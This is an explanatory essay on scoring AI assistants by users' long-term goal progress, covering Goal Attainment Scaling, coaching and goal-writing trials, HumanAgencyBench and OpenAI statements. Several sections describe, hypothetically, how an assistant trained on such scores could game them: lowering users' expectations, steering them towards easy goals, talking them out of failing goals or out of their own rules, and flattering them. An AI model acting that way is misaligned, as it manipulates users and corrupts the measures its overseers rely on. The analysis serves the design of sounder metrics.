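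The researchers tested five versions of the chatbot on 543 people in the UK in December 2024. The simplest version explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then left people to write their own. The fullest used GPT-4o to guide them step by step, suggest examples and give feedback. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average score for goal specificity was 2.15 with the simplest version and 3.62 with the fullest, and the average for plan quality was 0.85 with the simplest and 3.24 with the fullest. Adding feedback to the guidance made a clear difference, but adding only suggestions did not.

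However, people who used the fullest version had a weaker intention to carry out their plans, averaging 5.22 compared with 5.87 for those who used the simplest version. Spelling out a goal may have made them realize how much work it would take, or the chatbot's questions may have made the goal feel less like their own. Schimpf and colleagues point out that lower commitment isn't always bad, since some people may have discovered that the goal didn't suit them. The experiment ended there, so it didn't measure which group achieved more.

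Making a goal checkable can also narrow it. Ana doesn't want to file an objection for its own sake. Molinaro and colleagues would store each goal with answers to seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. The "why" links her objection to the landfill, and the "how" links it to the phone calls about wells. The company could then look up the county's eventual decision instead of treating the goal as finished once Ana has sent her letter.

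### Goal Attainment Scaling

The company still has to combine progress on very different goals into one number. Clinicians have a method for this called Goal Attainment Scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman published in 1968 for evaluating community mental health programmes. The person and the clinician describe five possible results for each goal, numbered from −2 to +2, with 0 for the result they expect. They also weight each goal by importance.

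Suppose Ana's father breaks his hip and spends two months on a rehabilitation ward. Before the two months begin, she agrees to these levels:

| Level | Visits to her father (weight 3) | Landfill objection (weight 2) | Sleep (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | One a week or none | No objection | Under 5 hours a night |
| −1 | Two a week | Objection without well tests | 5 to 6 hours |
| 0 | Three a week | Objection with tests from five wells | 6 to 7 hours |
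| +1 | Four a week | Objection with a hydrologist's report too | 7 to 8 hours |
| +2 | Five or more a week | County orders a new groundwater study | Over 8 hours |

Ana visits four times a week and files her objection with five well tests. She sleeps only five and a half hours a night, because she is up late reading about groundwater. Her levels are therefore +1, 0 and −1. If w is a goal's weight and x is its level, the overall score is

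T = 50 + 10Σwx / √(0.7Σw² + 0.3(Σw)²)

where Σ means adding up over all her goals. For Ana:

Σwx = 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = 2

Σw² = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14

(Σw)² = 6² = 36

T = 50 + 20 / √(9.8 + 10.8) ≈ 54.4

She would have scored 50 if she had done as well as she expected on every goal. The square root keeps scores comparable between people who have different numbers of goals or weight them differently. Kiresuk and Sherman assumed that a person who does well on one goal tends to do somewhat better on the others, with a correlation of 0.3. If each x also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the expression under the root is the variance of Σwx. T then has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so Ana did a little under half a standard deviation better than she expected.

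With these weights, moving up one level adds 6.6 points for visits, 4.4 for the objection and 2.2 for sleep. If Ana gave up one visit a week and slept an hour longer each night, T would fall from 54.4 to 50, though her score on a mood questionnaire would probably rise. An assistant trained to raise T would have reason to protect the visits, because Ana gave them the most weight.

She could still get the same score while falling short on one goal. Two visits a week, a new groundwater study and seven and a half hours of sleep would also give 54.4, although she would be seeing her father half as often. T also depends on what she expected. If she had set every visit level one visit lower, her four visits would count as +2 and her score would be 61.0, although she would be seeing her father no more often. An assistant that helps to set the levels could therefore raise its own score by encouraging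 her to expect less.

The source of each x matters as much as the formula. Suppose Ana adds a level for the county refusing the landfill, then moves away and never hears the decision. If the company asks her, its score can't reflect the refusal. If it looks up the county's published decision, the metric passes the invariance test for her cause, though the company has to leave that part of the score open for two years.

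### Crediting the assistant

T measures Ana's progress, but not how much the assistant contributed to it. Perhaps she visited four times a week because her brother drove her. To estimate the assistant's average effect, the company could offer it to a random half of the users who want it and compare the average T in each half.

For a single user, it would need a forecast of how far she would have got without help:

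credit = T at the end − T predicted without the assistant

If people with similar goals and circumstances usually reach 51, the assistant gets 3.4 points of credit for Ana's result. Her brother may deserve some of that credit, but such chance influences should largely cancel out over thousands of users. The company could then train a model to predict this credit from a conversation, much as it could train one to predict a change in well-being, and use the prediction as a reward.

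Molinaro and colleagues cite CollabLLM as an early version of the last step. Its developers simulated how a conversation might continue and rewarded replies that led to a good result later. This encouraged the model to ask about vague requests before answering them. Molinaro and colleagues want to extend the idea across separate tasks and sessions, since most current work on users' goals covers only what someone wants from a single session.

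Finishing a task in one session can be very different from advancing a goal over months. Suppose Ana asks for a letter to the county, and the assistant writes a complaint about smells. The county is considering only groundwater at this stage, so the letter doesn't help her. In another session, the assistant asks which of her neighbours have had their wells tested. She doesn't know, and logs off without a letter, but three weeks later she has five test results. A company that counted finished tasks would record the first session as a success and the second as a failure.

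Many requests aren't part of anything larger. If Ana wants to convert a recipe from cups to grams, the assistant's job is done once she has the right numbers, and a survey three months later would only annoy her. The company would need to recognize which requests belong to a longer goal. Even when a request does, the assistant may help most by changing the goal. Molinaro and colleagues note that finding a more important goal can be a good result even if the person completes fewer of her original goals.

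### What OpenAI and Altman have said about users' goals

In its statement of August 2025, OpenAI promised to help people "make progress, learn something new, or solve a problem", which could describe a goal that takes months. But it said it would measure success by whether users leave ChatGPT "having done what you came for", which means judging success at the end of a session. Ana came for a letter and left with one, so the complaint about smells would count as a success. The long-term measures OpenAI was working on could show that the letter had failed, but OpenAI didn't explain in the statement how it would collect that information.

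OpenAI's examples are also mixed. In one, the AI helps someone prepare for a hard conversation with their boss so that they walk in "feeling grounded and confident", which describes their feelings beforehand rather than what the conversation achieves. In another, someone with lab results learns which questions to ask their doctor, which is closer to an outcome.

The company added that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is partly right, since opening the app is a considered choice in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. But people also return when the last answer didn't work, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made participants more willing to return. If the county refuses the landfill, Ana will have no more objections to write, so her daily visits will stop once the assistant has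 helped her reach her goal.

OpenAI wrote that its goals are aligned with its users' because people who get real help will want to subscribe long term. That may hold for Ana's care of her father, which could go on for years, but it holds less well for any goal she can finish. OpenAI accepted that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and gave the example of an agent that books a doctor's appointment while the user is elsewhere, but it didn't say the same about fewer visits.

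According to Storyboard18's *AI dangers* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that month that OpenAI would be proud if people were getting good advice, "leveling up toward their own goals", and becoming more satisfied with their lives over years. He called this his current thinking, not company policy. These outcomes don't always occur together. Ana could get excellent advice and win her campaign while becoming less satisfied with her life, and Altman didn't explain how OpenAI should judge that case.

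He also wrote that treating adults like adults would sometimes mean pushing back on them "to ensure they are getting what they really want", as TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) reported. An assistant can do this only if it knows about a goal beyond the request. To tell Ana that a letter about smells won't help her, it would need to know that she wanted to stop the landfill and what the county was considering. Geekflare's *Sam Altman Talks About AI as ‘Life Coach’* paraphrases him as saying that OpenAI has tools to track how people's short- and long-term goals evolve, but gives no details of how they work.

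Altman made long-term goals an explicit principle when OpenAI launched its video app Sora later that year. In *Sora update #1* on his blog, he wrote that the company wanted to understand a user's "true goals" and help achieve them. His examples were getting fit, starting a business and being more connected to friends, all of which mainly concern the user's own life. He added that if someone truly just wants to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI will help with that too, although it wants people to use the app only if they think the time is well spent. For a user with that goal, every extra minute of scrolling is progress, so measuring goal progress would reward the same thing as measuring viewing time.

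Another of Altman's principles was that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives are better for having used Sora. If not, OpenAI would make significant changes or, if those failed, close the service. Sora could pass this test even if 49 per cent of users felt worse off. Users also judge their lives as a whole, so the test can't show whether anyone achieved the goals Altman wanted to support.

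### What the coaching trials measured

Psychologists were measuring progress on people's own goals well before companies talked about it. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Nicky Terblanche and colleagues compared human coaches with a chatbot that coached people through setting goals. Schimpf and colleagues report that people coached by the chatbot reached their goals about as well as those with human coaches, and that both groups did better than people who received only written information.

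A more recent trial, reported in the preprint *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026), compared a chatbot with a cheaper alternative, a written questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned 517 employed people in the UK and the US to one of three groups before they set three career goals for the coming month. One group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI coach that ran on Claude Sonnet. Another spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions on similar topics, such as their priorities and which activities energized them. The third only typed in their goals.

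Two weeks later, participants rated three statements about each goal from 1 to 7: that they had made a lot of progress, that they were on track, and that they had achieved it. The researchers analysed data from the 323 people who returned and passed the attention checks.

| Preparation | Participants analysed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 3.02 |
| Written questions | 111 | 3.34 |
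| AI coach | 107 | 3.45 |

The group coached by the AI reported 0.33 standard deviations more progress than the group with no preparation, a statistically significant difference. If progress follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen coached person would report more progress than a randomly chosen unprepared one about 59 per cent of the time. The coached group still averaged below the midpoint of the scale, though two weeks is a short time for goals people had set for a month.

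The coach's advantage over the written questions was 0.08 standard deviations, and it wasn't statistically significant. The trial was far too small to detect a difference of this size reliably, which would take 2,500 people in each group by the same rule of thumb as before (16/0.08²). The comparison may also favour the written questions, because 53 people in that group gave up before finishing, and those who stayed may have been unusually determined.

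The coached participants rated themselves 0.51 points more accountable for reaching their goals than people who had answered the written questions did, and each extra point of accountability went with 0.29 points more progress. Multiplied together, these give 0.15 points, enough to account for the whole difference in progress between the two groups. Accountability is therefore a plausible explanation, but the researchers randomly assigned only the coach. People who felt more accountable may have made more progress because they cared more about their goals.

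A review of 138 experiments, cited by Schimpf and colleagues, supports the explanation. Prompting people to monitor their progress helped them reach their goals, by 0.40 standard deviations on average, and the effect was larger when they made their progress public. Checking on Ana's goals may therefore help her even if the assistant's advice is useless. To make a fair comparison, a company would have to check just as often on users who don't have the assistant. An assistant trained on progress might also learn to keep reminding Ana that it was counting her visits.

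Leon was a career coach, but it was also instructed to follow what participants considered most important. About 40 per cent of the goals people set with it had nothing to do with their careers, compared with 13 per cent for those who had no preparation and 11 per cent for those who answered the written questions. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to ask about more than the task at hand. It also means the groups were rating their progress on different kinds of goals, some of which may be easier to advance in two weeks.

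Immediately after setting their goals, participants also rated how likely they were to recommend the system to a friend or colleague. The correlation between this rating and their progress two weeks later was 0.30. If both measures follow bell curves, someone in the more satisfied half had about a 60 per cent chance of also being in the half that made more progress, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Satisfaction is therefore some guide to progress, but it predicts a single user's progress poorly.

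The ratings people gave right after setting their goals were an even worse guide for choosing between the coach and the written questions. They favored the coach by 0.52 standard deviations, more than six times its advantage in reported progress two weeks later. A company that relied on these ratings would have concluded that the coach was much better, even though its users reported hardly any more progress.

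## What goal progress leaves out, and what could be added

Even a company that waited two weeks for the progress reports would have learned only how much progress people said they had made on the goals they listed. Much of what matters to Ana may never be on her list.

During her father's two months on the rehabilitation ward, she scored 54.4 points for her visits, her landfill objection and her sleep. Suppose she gives in on one visit and tells him, falsely, that his wife is just parking the car. She still scores 54.4, because none of her three goals involves honesty. By the invariance test, the score cannot measure her principle of honesty.

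She could list honesty as a fourth goal, but it doesn't suit a scale of progress. She expects to tell no lies and can't do better than that, so the two levels above her expectation stay empty. If she gives honesty the same weight as the visits and keeps to it perfectly, her score falls to 53.1, because a goal she meets exactly as expected adds nothing to the sum but still adds to the weights. If one lie puts her a level lower, an extra visit each week makes up for it:

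no lies, four visits a week: 53.1

one lie, five visits a week: 53.1

Her list of goals can include obligations, such as her visits. But many obligations arise after she has written it. On a Monday, for example, she promised Marek a lift that Friday, and few people list keeping their future promises as a goal.

### What goals crowd out

Writing goals down may also make people less likely to do things that aren't on the list. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, collected evidence of this in organizations. In one experiment they cite, students proofread a paragraph with grammatical mistakes and blatant errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given the goal of correcting one kind. Other research they cite suggests that people focused on a specific goal may do less to help their co-workers. If that holds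 outside the office, a target built on Ana's list could make Marek's lift less likely.

Their best-known examples come from companies. In the early 1990s Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour, and they overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Ford wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. The Pinto met both targets, but it could catch fire when hit from behind.

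Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had done much of the research supporting goal setting, replied with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* According to CBS News, they accused the critics of relying too heavily on anecdotes. The critics also had some experiments, including one in which people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to overstate their results, especially when they had narrowly missed it. Locke and Latham answered, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" In their rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that the finding wasn't typical, but suspected that it would be if more experiments gave people a chance to cheat.

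That leaves open how common the harm is. But according to the rejoinder, both sides accept that specific goals narrow people's attention. This narrowing is enough to cause problems for a metric that covers only listed goals.

Managers set the targets at Sears and Ford, whereas Ana sets her own and won't be fired for missing one. In Eller College of Management's *How should we be using goals* (2018), Ordóñez describes getting through a mile's swim by breaking its 36 laps into smaller sets. Still, people can become too attached to goals they have made their own. Ordóñez and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes the 1996 Everest disaster, in which eight climbers died, to two expedition leaders' fixation on the summit. On a measure of goal progress, a climber who reached the summit and died on the way down would get the highest score.

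### Goals that are easy to score

An assistant trained on goal progress can raise its score by helping Ana more or by steering her towards goals that score well. Suppose she has time for one of two goals this spring. The chances below are invented.

| Goal | Chance without the assistant | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand out 200 leaflets | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Get the county to refuse the landfill | 25% | 30% | 5 points |

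If the company counts goals achieved, training favours the leaflets. Crediting the assistant only for the difference it makes doesn't fix this, because the leaflets still score seven times as high as the refusal. For training to favour the refusal, Ana would have to give it more than seven times the weight of the leaflets. She may well value it that much, but she would have to know that the scoring method requires that weight.

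Ordóñez and colleagues describe the same temptation among executives, who can set themselves targets they are sure to meet. They also cite an experiment in which people given difficult goals for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality.

As with long-term satisfaction, the company has to decide what to do when Ana gives up a goal. Suppose a sound groundwater study convinces her during those two months that the site is safe, so she files no objection. If the company counts this as a failure at the lowest level, her score is 45.6, and training rewards an assistant for keeping her campaigning. Removing the goal instead raises her score to 55.8, but then training rewards an assistant for talking her out of anything that is going badly.

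Goal progress also doesn't show whether Ana's success harmed anyone. If the waste company builds its landfill outside the next town instead, she has still reached her goal.

The company could look up the county's decision, but it would have to take Ana's word for how often she visited her father. She has little to gain by deceiving her own assistant. But the AI career coach may have worked by making people feel accountable, and someone who feels accountable might also exaggerate her progress.

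### Goals written by a language model

Goals that an assistant writes for its user raise the same worry. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) compared such goals with goals that people wrote themselves, in a preregistered experiment in early 2026. The 470 participants, all US adults, first wrote at least 100 words about their past year. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read a short explanation of what makes a goal specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, then wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The other group received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and retyped them word for word.

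Another language model scored the form of every goal. Human raters who checked 90 of them found a similar gap.

| | Participant wrote the goals | Model wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the goals (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals are one's own (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in reaching the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
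| Expected difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Had acted on two or more goals after two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last row covers the 332 people who returned for the follow-up. "Acted" means they reported at least one concrete step towards a goal. People who had written their own goals also remembered them better, although the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

A company that judged goals by their form would choose the model's goals. These are easier to measure, and people expect them to be less difficult. A score for goal progress rewards both qualities. But people felt that these goals matched what they wanted less closely, so progress on them is weaker evidence that a user is achieving her own aims.

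Chi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to lost ownership, the feeling that a goal is one's own. Ownership statistically accounted for about a third of the difference in action. They think the causal direction is clear because they measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act. That seems too strong, because the model generated both the subject and the wording of the goals, and it had little information about each person beyond a short reflection. If the goals were a poor fit, people would both feel less ownership and do less. People who wrote their own goals could also pick things they were about to do anyway.

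Either explanation is a reason for Ana to choose her own goals. Chi and colleagues recommend that the user write the first draft and the model suggest revisions, and that the system ask "Does this feel like your goal?" No group in the experiment used this approach, so the experiment doesn't show how much ownership users would keep. In the earlier trial by Schimpf and colleagues, even guidance and feedback on people's own drafts were associated with a weaker intention to act.

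Doing more of the writing for people who doubt themselves could be especially harmful. The loss of ownership was about 55 per cent larger among people with low general confidence in their abilities than among those with high confidence, and Chi and colleagues expect less confident people to be the most likely to ask for help.

### How much assistants add to people's goals

Even when Ana chooses the goal, the assistant may supply much of its content. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) examined 638 real conversations in which people worked with AI models on programming, data analysis, writing or planning. The study used language models to break each goal into requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a day's itinerary, and to trace who introduced or influenced each one.

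Overall, the models did between 11 and 26 per cent of the goal-shaping, depending on the kind of task. They rarely set the main aim but supplied more of the details. In a comparison of three tasks, chat assistants introduced 33 per cent of the requirements in academic writing, 38 per cent in planning and 47 per cent in data analysis. When the researchers simulated users who gave only vague directions, the assistants' share of requirements rose from 31 to 70 per cent.

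These were goals for a single piece of work, so the percentages may not apply to a three-year campaign. But a company that measures progress would probably turn Ana's campaign into similar requirements. She says she wants to stop the landfill, and the assistant adds the five wells, the hydrologist and the deadline. The company would then be grading the assistant partly on targets it had written itself.

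This could inflate a score. In the simulations, the finished work met 62.7 per cent of the requirements that users created and 75.1 per cent of those that assistants created. Most of the difference came from requirements that the assistant introduced and carried out in the same turn. If Ana sets ten requirements and the assistant adds ten more, at these rates the overall share met rises from 62.7 to 68.9 per cent, although the assistant has met no more of her requirements.

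People may not notice which decisions they made and which the assistant made. Ten participants planned a trip with an assistant and then saw an analysis of their conversation. Nine said it showed them something they had missed, and one said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". A company could show Ana a similar record and let her remove the requirements she didn't want, but Kim and colleagues note that this analysis needs the full conversation and the user's consent.

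### Supporting agency in a conversation

Instead of scoring goals, a company could check whether its assistant behaves in ways that leave users in control. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to willingly shape her future through her actions, and tests six kinds of assistant behaviour that might support agency. For each kind, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another model graded the replies. The table gives average scores for 25 models released up to August 2025.

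| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for a crucial missing fact | 24.2% | GPT-5 (Thinking), 81.4% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, even if it costs the user something | 42.1% | Llama 4 Scout, 66.9% |
| Correct misinformation | Corrects a false statement in the message | 39.6% | GPT-5 (Thinking), 85.3% |
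| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80.5% |
| Encourage learning | Helps the user work out the answer | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 62.0% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 93.5% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but had the lowest average of the five developers for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 per cent. In a smaller check on nine models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9 per cent overall and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.3, while the other seven scored between 30.9 and 44.2. Every model scored 6.5 to 21.1 points higher when instructed to support the user's autonomy than when instructed to follow requests directly.

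The value manipulation test comes closest to covering Ana's honesty. An imaginary user with an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, has to choose between it and something most people would prefer, such as money. A good reply helps her act on the value. Ana makes a similar choice when she accepts worse sleep because she won't lie. However, Sturgeon and colleagues left out choices that would significantly harm other people, so the test doesn't measure what a model does when a user's principle conflicts with what she owes her father.

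A high score also doesn't mean that users achieve their aims. An assistant could ask Ana excellent questions, correct her facts and leave every decision to her, and the county could still approve the landfill. Another could write the winning objection without asking or teaching her anything. The benchmark grades only the reply, so by the invariance test the score can't reflect the county's decision. It comes closer to measuring Sen's agency freedom than agency achievement, although Ana's freedom also depends on things outside the conversation, such as whether the county lets residents object.

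The grading also relies on contestable judgments. At three in the morning, for example, Ana may reasonably want a recommendation instead of a question. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users will prefer assistants with lower scores, and say that developers shouldn't use the scores as optimization targets.

### Additions to a goal score

The company could protect a principle by keeping it out of the score and discarding any reply that breaks the rule Ana has given the assistant. A fifth visit could not then make up for a lie that the assistant suggested. Ana would have to do some work to state the rule and its exceptions, and the rule would cover only what the assistant writes. To find out what she says at the bedside, the company would have to question her or listen in, and listening in would be a serious invasion of her father's privacy. If a rule lowers the assistant's score,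 training may also favour an assistant that persuades her to relax it, so the company should at least not reward the assistant for progress that follows such a change.

To find out whether Ana meets her obligations, someone has to ask the people she owes them to. Asking Marek whether he got to his appointment would reveal the missed lift, which her own answers couldn't, and a nurse could report whether her father seems to be in pain. Questions to people in the next town could uncover harm that her campaign does there. But Marek would have to tell a company he may never have dealt with about his hospital visit, and he might not want Ana's assistant checking up on her. People with a stake in the answer can also exaggerate. The waste company would readily report that Ana's campaign was harming it. Narrow factual questions are harder to abuse than a general rating of how considerate she is, but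 they cover only the obligations that someone thought to ask about.

To catch goals that have gone out of date, the company could ask Ana every three months which goals she still wants and what she has taken on since. Such reviews appear to be uncommon. Chi and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found little or no support for re-evaluating goals in popular exercise apps. Reviews take some time, but manipulation is a much bigger concern, because a review is when an assistant could most easily talk her into easier goals. The questions should therefore come from someone who has no stake in the score, or from a separate model that the company doesn't train on that score.

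The company could also report Ana's visits, objection and sleep separately instead of adding them up. Anyone looking at the results would then see a drop in visits that better sleep would otherwise hide. This costs no extra privacy or effort from her, but it makes decisions harder. Suppose the company compares two versions of its assistant on four independent measures and releases the new one only if it looks no worse on any of them. If the versions are in fact equally good, each measure has about an even chance of favouring either one, so the new version passes only

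(1/2)⁴ ≈ 6 per cent

of the time. The company could ignore small losses, say up to 0.02 standard deviations, but twenty releases that each lost that much on the same measure would add up to 0.4. It would have to compare each new version with the original as well as with the last one. Managers may also end up watching whichever measure is easiest to move, like the people in the experiment who gave up quality to meet their quantity goals.

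These additions can be combined. Ana would write her goals, the assistant would help her revise them, her rules would exclude some replies before any scoring, and the company would check her progress against public records and a few other people's answers. Hardly anyone would accept all this for every request. A company could instead recruit a few thousand volunteers, pay them and the people they name for their time, and use the results to check whether the same version of the assistant scores best on a cheaper metric. The volunteers might differ from other users, especially from those with the most to hide or the least time. The cheaper metric could also stop agreeing with the full process once the company trained on it, so the company would have to repeat the check after each major round of training.
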